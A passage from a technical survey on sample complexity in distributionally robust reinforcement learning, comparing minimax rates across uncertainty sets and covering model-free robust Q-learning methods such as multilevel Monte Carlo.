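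So V̂ always lies on a curve that doesn't depend on the data from s. Changing u changes V_u by at most the same amount, so a grid over u alone is enough. With a spacing of 0.0004 between 0 and 10, the grid has 25,000 points, whose logarithm is about 10, regardless of the number of states. The argument requires the draws at different states to be independent, which a generative model guarantees but a single trajectory doesn't.

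### The first finite-sample analyses

Early convergence proofs for robust learning were asymptotic, so they covered only the limit of infinitely many samples. In *Finite-Sample Regret Bound for Distributionally Robust Offline Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied KL sets with historical data from another policy, and proved that with n data points the learned policy is within order 1/√n of the best robust one. This is the right dependence on n, but the bound contains a constant of the form exp(1/(β(1−γ))), where β is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula. Later accounts of the rest of the bound differ, with Jiao and Li giving it a factor of 1/(1−γ)² and Panaganti and Kalathil giving it 1/(1−γ)⁴.

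In *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021) objected that the hidden constant had led readers to think robust MDPs were exponentially harder than ordinary ones. Panaganti and Kalathil were working on the generative model at the same time, and both groups covered three kinds of uncertainty set. Up to constants and logarithms, all their bounds on the total number of draws equal S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) times a factor that depends on the set. The table uses γ = 0.9, σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and p_min = 0.1.

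| Set | Factor in Panaganti and Kalathil | Factor in Yang, Zhang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | (1+σ)²/σ² = 121 |
| Chi-square | 1+2ρ = 1.2 | (1+ρ)²/(√(1+ρ)−1)² ≈ 510 |
| KL | exp(1/(1−γ))/δ² ≈ 8.8 million | 1/(δ²·p_min²) = 40,000 |

Panaganti and Kalathil's full theorem for KL is looser still, with an exponent more than twice the one in the table.

The exponential comes from the logarithm in the KL dual. An error in estimating E0[exp(−V/λ)] changes the logarithm by roughly that error divided by the expectation, which can be as small as exp(−1/(λ(1−γ))). We can keep the expectation from getting this small by subtracting the lowest reachable value from V, which shifts the worst case by a known amount. The worst reachable state then has weight 1 and probability at least p_min, so the expectation is at least p_min, and a factor of 1/p_min² replaces the exponential.

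The factor 1/δ² arises because λ multiplies the logarithm, and the best λ can be anywhere up to 1/(δ(1−γ)). At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05 this limit is 200, although the best λ in the running example was only 10.81. As the radius δ shrinks to zero, the limit and the bound both go to infinity, even though the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, which needs only finitely many draws. Yang, Zhang and Zhang recognise this and suggest using the non-robust analysis for very small radii, which means treating the robust and nominal values as equal. For KL, the two differ by at most γ√(2δ)/(1−γ)². Keeping that below 0.05 at γ = 0.9 requires δ below about 0.00000015, so the suggestion doesn't help for most small radii.

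The factor S² has a different cause in each proof. Yang, Zhang and Zhang require their bound to hold for all value tables and all A^S deterministic policies, and each requirement adds a term proportional to S. Panaganti and Kalathil use a version of the total variation dual whose variable is a vector with one entry per state, so their bound would have the factor of S even for a fixed value table. The dual with a single cap avoids this factor. Panaganti and Kalathil wrote that it was unclear whether the extra factors were fundamental.

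*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proved that, for total variation, this kind of algorithm needs a number of draws proportional to SA. For KL, Wang and colleagues now have a bound that grows at most linearly in S and in 1/p_min.

For s-rectangular sets, Yang, Zhang and Zhang's bounds grow by a further factor of A for L1 and KL and of A² for chi-square, because the best policy may randomise, so the proof has to cover infinitely many policies. For a fixed dataset, 1/ν_min replaces the factor SA in their bounds, where ν_min is the smallest share of the data that any observed state-action pair receives. They also proved that the error in the estimated robust value becomes normally distributed as n grows, which allows confidence intervals. In their simulations with large samples, the intervals contained the true value about as often as predicted.

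Experiments also suggested that the sample sizes shown to be sufficient were far larger than necessary. Panaganti and Kalathil trained policies for a gambler who bets on a biased coin, using 100, 500 and 3,000 draws per state-action pair. At the larger sample sizes, the learned policy won nearly as often as the exact robust policy when they lowered the coin's probability of heads from its nominal 0.6.

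### An error budget for γ = 0.9

In a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and a total variation set, a user might want a loss of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Values range up to 10, so the target is 1 per cent of the range. The user has to divide the 0.1 among the sources of error, and should allow most of it for estimation error because extra sweeps take much less computation than extra draws.

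| Source of error | Bound on the loss | Share | What the share requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite number of draws | 18·e | 0.08 | e ≤ 0.0044 |
| Inexact search over the dual variable | 180·τ | 0.01 | τ ≤ 0.000055 |
| Stopping after K sweeps | 200·0.9^K | 0.01 | K ≥ 94 |

The dual is exact here, so there is no surrogate error, and a program that sorts the values could also give the search's share of the error to estimation. The 94 sweeps are close to the 85 that Panaganti and Kalathil's theorem requires at the same γ and ε, and to the 96 that Wang and colleagues' theorem requires for KL. Raising the stopping share from 0.01 to 0.05 would save only 15 sweeps. If the extra 0.04 came from the estimation share, that share would halve and the number of draws would quadruple, because the estimation error falls like 1/√N.

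How many draws guarantee e ≤ 0.0044 depends on the proof, although the program is the same in every case.

| Argument | Sufficient draws per pair |
|---|---|
| Bound over all value tables (Panaganti and Kalathil's theorem) | 1.4 trillion |
| Bound at V* only, with the factor of 180 | 3.3 billion |
| Bound along the curve V_u | 73 million |

The first row splits the target of 0.1 as the theorem does. In the second, we remove the factor of S without the finer argument by never evaluating the error at V̂, but the square of the effective horizon then multiplies the estimation error.

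Even 73 million draws is a pessimistic figure. In the running example, the estimate at a single pair has a standard error of 0.0044 after about 490,000 draws. The guarantee requires more because it covers 10,000 pairs at once and because Hoeffding's inequality uses the full range of 10, whereas the standard deviation is 3.1. It also assumes that the errors at all pairs push the value in the same direction at every step. Analyses that use the variance instead of the range need far fewer draws when the horizon is long. With the range-based bound, raising γ to 0.99 under the same budget increases the number of sweeps from 94 to 1,444 and the number of draws by a factor of about 12,000.

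## Deciding how many simulator samples to draw

The error budget for γ = 0.9 showed that 73 million draws per state-action pair are enough to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, but fewer might be enough. Finding out how many are needed takes both an upper and a lower bound. An upper bound is a number of draws with which some algorithm succeeds on every MDP of a given size, discount factor and radius. A lower bound is a number with which every algorithm fails on at least one of those MDPs. If the two bounds agree up to constants and logarithms, their common value is called the minimax rate, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than those factors.

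Lower-bound proofs typically construct two MDPs so similar that the draws don't reliably show which one they came from, although no policy is within ε of optimal in both. In the total variation theorem that Chen and colleagues present, any algorithm with too few draws fails to find a policy within ε of optimal in one of the two MDPs with probability at least 1/8. These MDPs are designed to be difficult, so a user's problem may need far fewer draws.

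For ordinary MDPs with a generative model, the minimax rate is SA/((1−γ)³ε²) draws in total. A rough argument explains the cube. Let H be the range of the value function, the difference between its highest and lowest values. Rewards add at most 1 per step, so a process that loses H in one transition needs about H steps to make up the loss. Such losses can therefore happen only about once every H steps, and a loss of H with probability 1/H has a variance of about H. With N draws, the estimated mean at one state-action pair is off by about √(H/N), and these errors add up over the effective horizon to √(H/N)/(1−γ). Setting this equal to ε gives

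N ≈ H/((1−γ)²ε²).

In an ordinary MDP, H can equal 1/(1−γ), which produces the cube of the effective horizon. The 73 million figure came from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for a variance of order H² and so gives the fourth power. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* makes the argument precise by proving that the discounted sum of the next value's standard deviations over all future steps is at most √(8H)/(γ(1−γ)).

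### Total variation: the adversary narrows the range

A robust MDP with a total variation set can have a much smaller H. The adversary may always take a share σ of the probability of every next state and give it to the worst state in the problem, so no state is worth more than

1 + γ·[(1−σ)·V_max + σ·V_min].

Applying this to the best state and subtracting V_min from both sides gives

V_max − V_min ≤ 1 + γ(1−σ)·(V_max − V_min) − (1−γ)·V_min.

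The last term can only lower the right side, so the range is at most 1/(1−γ(1−σ)). At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, this bound is 9.2 instead of 100. A state can't be worth much more than the worst one because the adversary would soon move the process out of it.

*The Curious Price* proves a slightly looser version, 1/(γ·max(1−γ, σ)), and uses it to show that value iteration on an estimated model succeeds with a number of draws of order

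SA/((1−γ)²·max(1−γ, σ)·ε²).

This is the rough formula with the new H, and the paper's lower bound matches it for radii σ that are not too close to 1. The rate equals that of an ordinary MDP when σ is below 1−γ. Above that threshold, the robust problem needs fewer draws by a factor of σ/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, but 1 at γ = 0.9 and the same σ.

The guarantee covers any planning method that solves the estimated model accurately enough, so a user can replace value iteration with a faster solver without drawing more samples. For a fixed dataset, 1/ν_min replaces SA, as in the earlier bounds. Methods that don't store a model can need more samples, and Jiao and Li's Q-learning bound has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ).

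The saving compares problems with the same ε. An error of 1 is a larger share of a range of 9 than of a range of 100, so the learner distinguishes less finely between states when the range is smaller. The saving is also not a reason to choose a larger radius σ, because changing σ changes the policy to be learned.

### Norm balls, contamination and Wasserstein

An L1 ball with radius β is a total variation ball with σ = β/2, so the same rate applies. For general L_p balls, Wang and colleagues cite a minimax rate by Clavier, Shi and others (2024) of

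SA/((1−γ)²ε²) · min{1/β, 1/(1−γ)}.

The range shrinks here for the same reason. A vector's L_p norm never exceeds its L1 norm, so every L_p ball contains the L1 ball of the same radius. The adversary in the L_p ball can therefore move at least β/2 of probability to the worst state.

For contamination sets, Wang and colleagues cite an upper bound of order SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²). We can get a much smaller number from the earlier observation that a contamination set with radius R only lowers the discount factor to γ' = γ(1−R). Let U(s) be the value of a policy in the ordinary MDP with discount factor γ'. Solving the robust equation for the same policy gives

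V(s) = U(s) + γR·U_min/(1−γ).

A loss of x in the ordinary MDP therefore becomes a robust loss of at most x·(1−γ')/(1−γ), which is 10.9x at γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1. To keep the robust loss below ε, the learner has to solve the ordinary MDP to within ε(1−γ)/(1−γ'). Inserting this accuracy and the discount factor γ' into the non-robust rate gives

SA/((1−γ)²·(1−γ')·ε²).

With the same numbers, this is 9 per cent of the non-robust requirement at discount factor γ, nearly the same saving as for total variation. The shorter horizon would save more if the robust problem did not also magnify every loss.

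For Wasserstein sets, the range-based argument from the error budget still works. The adjusted value in the Wasserstein dual always lies between V_min and V(s'), so its range is no larger than that of V, and a fine grid over the single dual variable λ adds only a logarithmic term. On the order of SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) draws therefore suffice. This is only an upper bound, and a variance-based analysis might remove one factor of the effective horizon.

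### Chi-square: the adversary magnifies estimation errors

A chi-square set never makes the minimax rate smaller, and with a large enough radius it makes the rate larger. Chen and colleagues give the current bounds. Compared with the non-robust rate, the number of draws that suffices is larger by a factor of

1 + max(√ρ, ρ)/(1−γ),

and the number that any algorithm needs is larger by a factor of 1 + ρ/(1−γ). The bounds agree when ρ is at most about (1−γ)² or at least about 1. Between these values they can differ by up to 1/√(1−γ), with the largest gap near ρ = 1−γ. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, robustness multiplies the requirement by at least 11 and at most 33, leaving aside constants.

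*The Curious Price* gave an upper bound of SA(1+ρ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²), which didn't shrink to the non-robust rate as the radius ρ went to zero. Its lower bound fell and then rose again as ρ grew, whereas the current lower bound rises steadily.

An adversary can magnify an estimation error. For example, a machine earns 1 per step but breaks permanently with probability p in each step, after which it earns nothing. A chi-square adversary raises the probability of a breakdown from p to p + √(ρ·p(1−p)). The square root is steep when p is small, so a small error in the estimate of p causes a much larger error in the worst-case probability. At ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the worst-case probability changes six times as much as p does. A total variation adversary raises the probability to p + σ, so an error in p changes the worst-case probability by the same amount.

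The table gives the typical error in the machine's value after 100,000 draws at γ = 0.99.

| Update | Error when p = 0.001 | Error when p = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Without robustness, the error falls as breakdowns become rarer, because they matter less. With the chi-square set, the error rises instead, until it levels off near 5. In the second column, the chi-square update needs about 19 times as many draws as the non-robust one for the same error.

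The total variation error is about a hundredth of the non-robust error, which corresponds to 10,000 times fewer draws. This is far more than the factor of ten in the minimax rates. This machine is an easy case for total variation because the adversary breaks it within about ten steps, and later errors don't matter. If the machine could be repaired, errors would add up over the whole effective horizon, as they do in the hardest MDPs.

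A chi-square adversary can give only a little probability to next states that are very rare under the simulator, so a good state can stay much better than the worst one for the whole horizon. The range of values therefore doesn't narrow as it does under a total variation adversary.

### KL: from an exponential bound to the present one

The 2021 bounds for KL sets contained a factor of either exp(1/(1−γ)), which is about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99, or 1/p_min², where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability. Later work reduced 1/p_min² to 1/p_min and removed two other factors, S and one that grew as the radius shrank. According to Wang and colleagues, the best upper bound before theirs was SA/(p_min(1−γ)⁴ε²). Even at δ = 0, where the robust problem is an ordinary MDP, that bound exceeded the non-robust rate by a factor of 1/(p_min(1−γ)), or 10,000 at γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.01.

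Their 2026 theorems give different bounds for different radii. In this table, p stands for p_min. The entries above the last row are multiples of the non-robust rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²), without logarithms.

| Radius δ | Draws that suffice | Draws that any algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1−γ | min{exp(2δ/p), 1+2√δ/p, 2/p} + √δ/(1−γ) | 1 |
| From 1−γ to 1 | Same as above | max{1, δ·exp(δ)/(1−γ), δ²(1−γ)/p} |
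| From 1 to log(1/p) | 1/p + exp(δ)/(1−γ) | Same as above |
| log(1/p) or more | SA/p in total | SA/p in total |

When the radius is below both (1−γ)² and p_min, the first row reduces to the non-robust rate. The proof shows this by relating the extra variance from the KL problem to the variance of the value function under the worst-case kernel. For δ up to 1, the result improves on the previous bound by at least the smaller of 1/p_min and 1/(1−γ).

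The lower bound shows that at a KL radius of order 1, every algorithm needs at least 1/(1−γ) times as many draws as in an ordinary MDP. The 1/p_min term becomes the larger one when p_min is very small. Its proof uses a different pair of MDPs and requires p_min to be at most 1/8.

The gap between the bounds is largest around δ = 1−γ. At γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.0001, the bounds differ there by a factor of roughly √δ/p_min = 1,000. Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that the gap is at most the larger of 1/(1−γ) and (1−γ)/p_min, which would be 100 here, but their theorems don't support a gap that small.

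### Why rare transitions matter

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.99 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.01. A hundred draws miss the bad state with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The effect of a miss on the estimate depends on the uncertainty set.

| Worst case | True value | Estimate if the draws miss the bad state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust mean | 9.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
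| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.00 | 0.10 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.1 | 9.59 | 10 | 0.41 |
| KL, δ = 0.05 | 9.45 | 10 | 0.55 |

The total variation program still uses the bad state's value from the value table, but the KL and chi-square programs treat the action as perfectly safe.

The chi-square estimate has the same problem, even though the chi-square bounds don't contain p_min. It differs from KL when the transition is much rarer. A chi-square adversary with ρ = 0.1 can raise a probability of one in a million to only about 0.0003, so missing that transition hardly matters. A KL adversary with δ = 0.05 can raise it to 0.0064. A learner with a hundred thousand draws would probably never see this transition, yet it lowers the true worst case by 0.06 if the values are again 10 and 0. As a transition's probability shrinks, the number of draws needed to see it rises in inverse proportion,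 but under KL the error from missing it falls only logarithmically.

A user rarely knows p_min in advance and can't reliably estimate it from the draws, because the smallest observed frequency excludes transitions that were never drawn. But if a next state never appears in N draws, its probability is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. After 300 draws, for example, an unseen transition could still have a probability of almost 0.01. N is large enough in this respect if a physical argument rules out transitions with probability below 3/N, or if such transitions would do little harm even after the adversary has raised their probability.

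Once the radius δ reaches log(1/p_min), the problem becomes the worst-path problem, for which Wang and colleagues take the rate from Deng, Khan and Zou (2025). The exact probabilities no longer matter, and the learner only has to discover which next states are possible. After it has seen them all, its estimate of the robust value is exact, so the number of samples needed is of order SA/p_min and doesn't depend on ε. Just below this radius, the probabilities still matter, and the number of samples needed still grows like 1/ε².

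### The rates in one small problem

Consider an MDP with 20 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.99 and a smallest positive transition probability of 0.01. Values can reach 100, and the user wants a loss of at most 1. The table shows the total number of draws the formulas give across all 100 state-action pairs, with every omitted constant and logarithm set to 1.

| Set and radius | Draws that any algorithm needs | Draws that suffice |
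|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | 100 million | 100 million |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.1 | 1.1 billion | 3.3 billion |
| KL, δ = 0.05 | 530 million | 6.8 billion |
| KL, δ = 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

We shouldn't use these figures directly as sample sizes. In the error budget at γ = 0.9, constants and logarithms made the requirement 73 times the bare rate. The formula for L_p balls gives 5 million for an L1 radius of 0.2, although this set is identical to the total variation set in the table. In the last row, seeing every possible transition (up to 2,000) with 95 per cent confidence takes about 106,000 draws rather than 10,000. The lower-bound theorems also formally cover only errors smaller than 1 (for KL with δ = 0.05, ε has to be below about 0.02).

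The ratios between rows are more reliable than the totals, and they don't depend on ε, except in the last row. A factor of 10 or more between total variation and chi-square is large enough to affect the choice of uncertainty set if the simulator is slow. The constants alone could account for factors of 2 or 3. The factor of 13 between the two KL figures reflects what theorists have not yet proved, so the true requirement could be near either figure.

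The user can estimate the missing constant for their own MDP by drawing two independent pilot batches of the same size, running robust value iteration on each and comparing the value tables. The error falls like 1/√N, so if the tables differ by up to 4 and the target error is 1, the user needs about 16 times as many draws. Two batches can agree because both missed the same rare transition, so with KL or chi-square sets the user should also check the 3/N limit.

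### Average reward

For some systems that run indefinitely, the objective is the long-run average reward per step rather than a discounted sum. This setting has no discount factor and therefore no effective horizon, so sample bounds usually use the span of the bias function to measure how long a mistake keeps reducing reward. The bias of a state is the total extra reward, relative to the long-run average, that the process collects by starting there. The span is the difference between the largest and smallest bias across states.

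Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works, breaks with probability 0.01 and, when broken, starts working again with probability 0.1. It works 0.1/0.11 = 91 per cent of the time. Starting with a broken machine instead of a working one reduces total reward by 1/0.11 = 9.1, which is the span. Without robustness, the minimax rate is SA·H0/ε², where H0 is the span under the nominal kernel and ε is now an error in reward per step.

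Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, proved matching bounds for total variation sets in which each state-action pair has a radius of at most σ. They assume that under every policy and every kernel in the set, the process settles into a single group of recurring states. Let Hσ be the span of the robust problem. Up to logarithms, the required number of draws is SA/ε² times

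- min{H0, Hσ}, if ε is above roughly σH0
- min{H0, Hσ} + σHσ², if ε is below it.

The threshold σH0 is the most the adversary can lower the best average reward. In the machine example with σ = 0.05, the adversary raises the probability of a breakdown to 0.06 and lowers that of a repair to 0.05. The average reward falls from 0.909 to 0.455, a loss of 0.05·9.1. If the user can tolerate an error larger than σH0, the learner can ignore the adversary and solve the nominal problem. For a smaller error, it must also estimate the adversary's effect. The machine's span stays at 9.1 under the worst kernel, so the factor rises from 9.1 to 9.1 + 0.05·9.1² = 13.2.

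Earlier upper bounds for robust problems grew with the square of the span. The new rate keeps the square but multiplies it by σ. If every state-action pair has the full radius σ, the range argument for total variation also works without discounting and gives Hσ ≤ 1/σ. The extra term σHσ² is then at most Hσ, so the sample requirement is at most of order SA/(σε²). This agrees with the discounted rate for σ above 1−γ, because an error of ε per step adds up to ε/(1−γ) in discounted value. The extra term dominates only when some pairs have a smaller radius than others, which Yang, Chen and Chi allow.

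Their algorithm reaches these rates by turning the problem into a discounted one and solving it on an estimated model. If the spans are known, it uses the nominal model when H0 is below Hσ and the tolerance is high, and the robust model otherwise. A second version uses the data to choose between the models and set the discount factor, and it achieves the same rate.

Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, cover KL, total variation and Wasserstein sets, as well as a family of divergences that includes chi-square, and allow both (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. For KL and that family, they need only a weaker condition on the nominal model, called weak communication. It requires that some policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy. They also limit the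 radius for these sets so that the adversary can't remove a transition completely. Otherwise it might cut the only connection between two parts of the state space, and the average reward would depend on the starting state. Total variation and Wasserstein sets need neither condition, only a positive radius.

Lu and colleagues prove that on the order of SA·H²/(p_min·ε²) draws are enough to estimate the best robust average reward, and SA·H²/(p_min²·ε²) are enough to learn a good policy, where H is the span of the robust problem. At p_min = 0.01, the 1/p_min² in the policy bound is a factor of 10,000, which Yang, Chen and Chi's rate for total variation doesn't have. Lu and colleagues show that their bounds on the span are nearly tight, but they don't prove a lower bound on the number of draws. For total variation, the extra factor may therefore come from their proof, which treats all the sets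 together, rather than from the weaker assumptions.

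## Updating from a few samples at a time

Value iteration on an estimated model stores S²A observed frequencies, which can be too many to fit in memory. A model-free learner stores only Q-values and a few other numbers per state-action pair, and it discards each draw after using it. Ordinary Q-learning works this way. After the simulator moves from state s to s' under action a, the learner updates one entry of its table:

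Q(s,a) ← (1−α)·Q(s,a) + α·( r(s,a) + γ·V(s') ).

The bracketed term is the target and α is a small step size, so each Q-value is a running average of recent targets. Averaging cancels the noise in single draws, but it can't correct targets that are too high on average, as the obvious target is in a robust problem.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

The obvious target is the plug-in estimate, which treats the latest n draws as the nominal distribution and computes the worst case around them. On average, this estimate is at least as high as the true worst case. Every dual form in the earlier sections is a maximum over one or two numbers. When those numbers are fixed, the expression being maximized is either linear in the nominal distribution, as for total variation, or convex in it, as for KL, where it contains minus a logarithm. The maximum is therefore convex in the nominal distribution.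 The observed frequencies average to P0, so by Jensen's inequality the average plug-in estimate is at least the value at P0. Part of the excess arises because the maximization uses the dual variable that is best for the draws, which is usually not the best one for P0.

The table shows the average excess in the running example (values 10, 6 and 0 with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1).

| Draws in the estimate | Excess for KL, δ = 0.05 | Excess for total variation, σ = 0.1 |
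|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 0.01 | practically 0 |

With one draw, the observed distribution puts probability 1 on a single state. A KL or chi-square set around it contains no other distribution, so the estimate is V(s') and averages 7.4, with no robustness. A learner that uses this target is running ordinary Q-learning, whatever the radius.

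With total variation, the adversary moves σ of the probability from the observed state to the worst one. The estimate is (1−σ)·V(s') + σ·V_min, which averages 6.66 instead of the correct 6.4. This is the contamination formula with R = σ, so the learner solves the contamination problem, and its policy is the non-robust one for a discount factor of γ(1−σ).

The excess also builds up over the effective horizon. If every estimate of the worst-case next value is too high by 0.1 on average, the Q-values can end up too high by 0.9 at γ = 0.9.

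### Contamination sets need only one draw

For a contamination set, the worst case is linear in P0, so Jensen's inequality becomes an equality and the bias disappears. Wang and Zou built a robust version of Q-learning on this fact. Written for rewards, their update is

Q(s,a) ← (1−α)·Q(s,a) + α·( r(s,a) + γ(1−R)·V(s') + γR·V_min ).

The learner stores only the Q-table and can learn from a single trajectory. Wang and Zou prove that the Q-values converge to the robust solution for every discount factor below 1 if the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. An earlier method by Roy and colleagues (2017) replaced the uncertainty set with one that did not depend on the nominal kernel, and its convergence proof excluded discount factors close to 1.

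Wang and Zou also bound the number of steps that suffice for an error of order ε. Without constants and logarithms, it is

1/(μ_min(1−γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1−γ)),

where μ_min is the long-run share of steps spent at the least visited state-action pair and t_mix is the mixing time. This matches the bound for ordinary Q-learning available at the time. Jiao and Li cite a newer bound for ordinary Q-learning with (1−γ)⁴ in place of (1−γ)⁵. We can apply it to the equivalent non-robust problem with discount factor γ' = γ(1−R), solved to the higher accuracy that the conversion requires. The first term then becomes 1/(μ_min(1−γ)²(1−γ')²ε²), which is about 12,000 times smaller than Wang and Zou's at γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1.

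Wang and Zou trained policies on two standard test problems, crossing a frozen lake with holes and balancing a pole on a cart, with a disturbance that sent the process to a random state with some probability. They tested the policies without the disturbance. Over 30 trajectories, robust Q-learning generally earned much more than ordinary Q-learning, and its lead grew as the disturbance and R increased. But ordinary Q-learning with discount factor γ(1−R) would converge to the same policy as the robust version, so the lead may come entirely from the shorter planning horizon.

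*Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* still builds on this algorithm. The penalties for norm balls also give an unbiased target from one draw, as long as the radius is small enough to avoid negative probabilities.

### Larger batches

For the other sets, the simplest remedy is to use more draws in each update. In the running example with KL, the excess is about 0.9/n for a large batch of n draws. Getting the Q-values right to within 0.1 at γ = 0.9 requires an excess below about 0.011 per update, which takes around 80 draws. The required batch grows like 1/ε as the allowed error ε shrinks, and according to Wang and Zhang, existing batch methods for robust Q-learning and policy gradients need at least on the order of 1/ε draws per update.

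Value iteration on an estimated model has the same bias, but it hardly matters there. With 1,000 draws per pair, the bias adds about 0.001, while the random error of the estimate is about 0.1. In Q-learning, the random error keeps shrinking as updates accumulate, while the bias stays the same size.

Larger batches don't necessarily increase the total number of draws, because each update is less noisy and the learner needs fewer updates. However, the user has to choose the batch size for a particular accuracy, and further updates can't improve on that accuracy. Batches also require a generative model. Wang and Zhang add that such methods are not model-free in the usual sense, since each batch is in effect an estimate of the transition probabilities.

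The excess can also fall much more slowly than 1/n. With total variation, it almost vanished after ten draws because the worst case is linear in P0 as long as the best state has enough probability to supply the adversary's whole budget. At σ = 0.5, the best state has exactly enough. The adversary therefore has to take some probability from the second-best state whenever the best state's observed frequency is too low, but still takes it all from the best state when that frequency is too high. At this σ, the excess is about 0.8/√n, which is 0.08 with 100 draws and 0.008 with 10,000.

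Variance reduction, which Wainwright (2019) developed for ordinary Q-learning, makes batches more efficient. The learner fixes a reference table and estimates its Bellman update accurately with a large batch. For the next several rounds, it uses small batches to estimate only the difference between the current table's update and the reference table's update. Because the two tables are similar, the estimate of this difference has little noise. The learner then adopts the current table as the new reference and repeats the process.

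Ordinary Q-learning needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) draws from a generative model, and variance reduction lowers this to the minimax rate of SA/((1−γ)³ε²). Variance reduction also removes a factor of 1/(1−γ) from the bound for the robust version with KL sets, which Shengbo Wang, Nian Si and colleagues published in 2024. Wang, Bastian and colleagues list that bound as SA/(p_min³(1−γ)⁵ε²) without variance reduction and SA/(p_min³(1−γ)⁴ε²) with it.

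### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Choosing the batch size at random can remove the bias completely, even though most batches are small. Liu and colleagues introduced this idea to robust Q-learning in 2022. Wang, Si and colleagues turned it into an algorithm with a finite sample bound in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023). For a KL set, each estimate of the worst case takes four steps.

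1. Draw a random level N, which equals n with probability p_n = g(1−g)^n for a chosen g between 0 and 1.
2. Draw 2^(N+1) next states from the simulator.
3. Compute the plug-in estimate from all the draws, then from the odd-numbered ones alone and from the even-numbered ones alone. Let Δ be the first result minus the average of the other two.
4. Return V(s'₁) + Δ/p_N, where s'₁ is the first draw.

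To see why the bias disappears, let b_k be the average plug-in estimate from 2^k draws. At level n, the average of Δ is b_(n+1) − b_n. That level occurs with probability p_n, which the division by p_n cancels. The returned number therefore has the average

b_0 + (b_1 − b_0) + (b_2 − b_1) + …

Everything cancels except the limit of b_k, which is the true worst case. In the running example with δ = 0.05, the sums start at 7.40, fall to 6.92 after the first correction and approach 6.37.

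A single estimate can be far from the average. With g = 5/8, the level is 0 with probability 5/8, and the learner then makes two draws. If the first lands in the state worth 10 and the second in the state worth 0, the plug-in estimate from both draws is 3.43 and the average of the two single-draw estimates is 5, so Δ = −1.57 and the returned value is 10 − 1.57/0.625 = 7.49. If the order is reversed, the returned value is −2.51, which is below the value of every state. At level 5, the learner makes 64 draws and multiplies Δ by about 216.

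The choice of g balances the number of draws against the variance. The average number of draws per estimate is 2g/(2g−1) when g > 1/2, which gives 5 at g = 5/8, and is infinite when g ≤ 1/2. If g is too large, high levels become so rare that dividing by p_N makes the variance infinite. When the worst case is a smooth function of the nominal distribution, Δ shrinks like 2^(−n), so level n contributes about (1/(4(1−g)))^n to the variance, and the sum over levels is finite only when g < 3/4.

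Liu and colleagues choose g below 1/2, so the average number of draws per update is infinite. Wang, Si and colleagues choose g between 1/2 and 3/4. Their rewards are also random and uncertain, which doubles the average number of draws at g = 5/8, from 5 to 10. They then use the estimate as the target of an ordinary Q-learning step at every state-action pair.

They prove that the expected total number of draws is at most of order

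SA / (p_min⁶·δ⁴·(1−γ)⁵·ε²),

provided that 1−e^(−δ) is at most p_min/2. This condition limits δ to about half of p_min. The running example just satisfies it, since p_min = 0.1 allows δ up to 0.051. Under this limit, 1/δ⁴ is at least roughly 16/p_min⁴, so the bound grows at least like 1/p_min¹⁰. Wang, Si and colleagues don't consider it tight. They expect the factor 1/δ⁴ to disappear for small δ, because the algorithm then behaves like ordinary Q-learning.

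Their experiments suggest that the sample bound's dependence on the horizon can be improved. On a four-state MDP designed to be hard for ordinary Q-learning, the average error over 200 runs fell like one over the square root of the number of updates. After a fixed number of updates, it grew like 1/(1−γ)², which corresponds to a sample bound that scales with 1/(1−γ)⁴ instead of 1/(1−γ)⁵. They also compared their choice of g with the earlier one on an inventory problem with stock levels from 0 to 7, γ = 0.7 and δ = 0.5. Over 300 runs, their version had a smaller error for the same number of draws and varied much less, while the older version's error curve jumped because of occasional huge batches. Demand was uniform over eight values, so the theorem would allow δ only up to about 0.06. The algorithm still converged at nearly eight times that radius, which suggests that the condition is stricter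 than necessary.

The condition on δ keeps the worst case smooth. At a kink like the one for total variation at σ = 0.5, Δ shrinks only at the rate 2^(−n/2). The variance is then finite only if g is below 1/2, but the average number of draws is finite only if g is above 1/2, so no g makes both finite.

*Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) avoids this conflict by setting the parameter to 1/2 and capping the level. Each level then adds one draw on average. With a cap at level 10, an estimate needs about a dozen draws on average but has the same bias as one computed from a batch of 2,048 draws. The method works for KL sets of any radius. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses capped levels for KL and chi-square sets when the objective is the long-run average reward. As in variance reduction,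 its algorithm estimates only the change in the robust update from one Q-table to the next.

### Learning the dual variable from earlier draws

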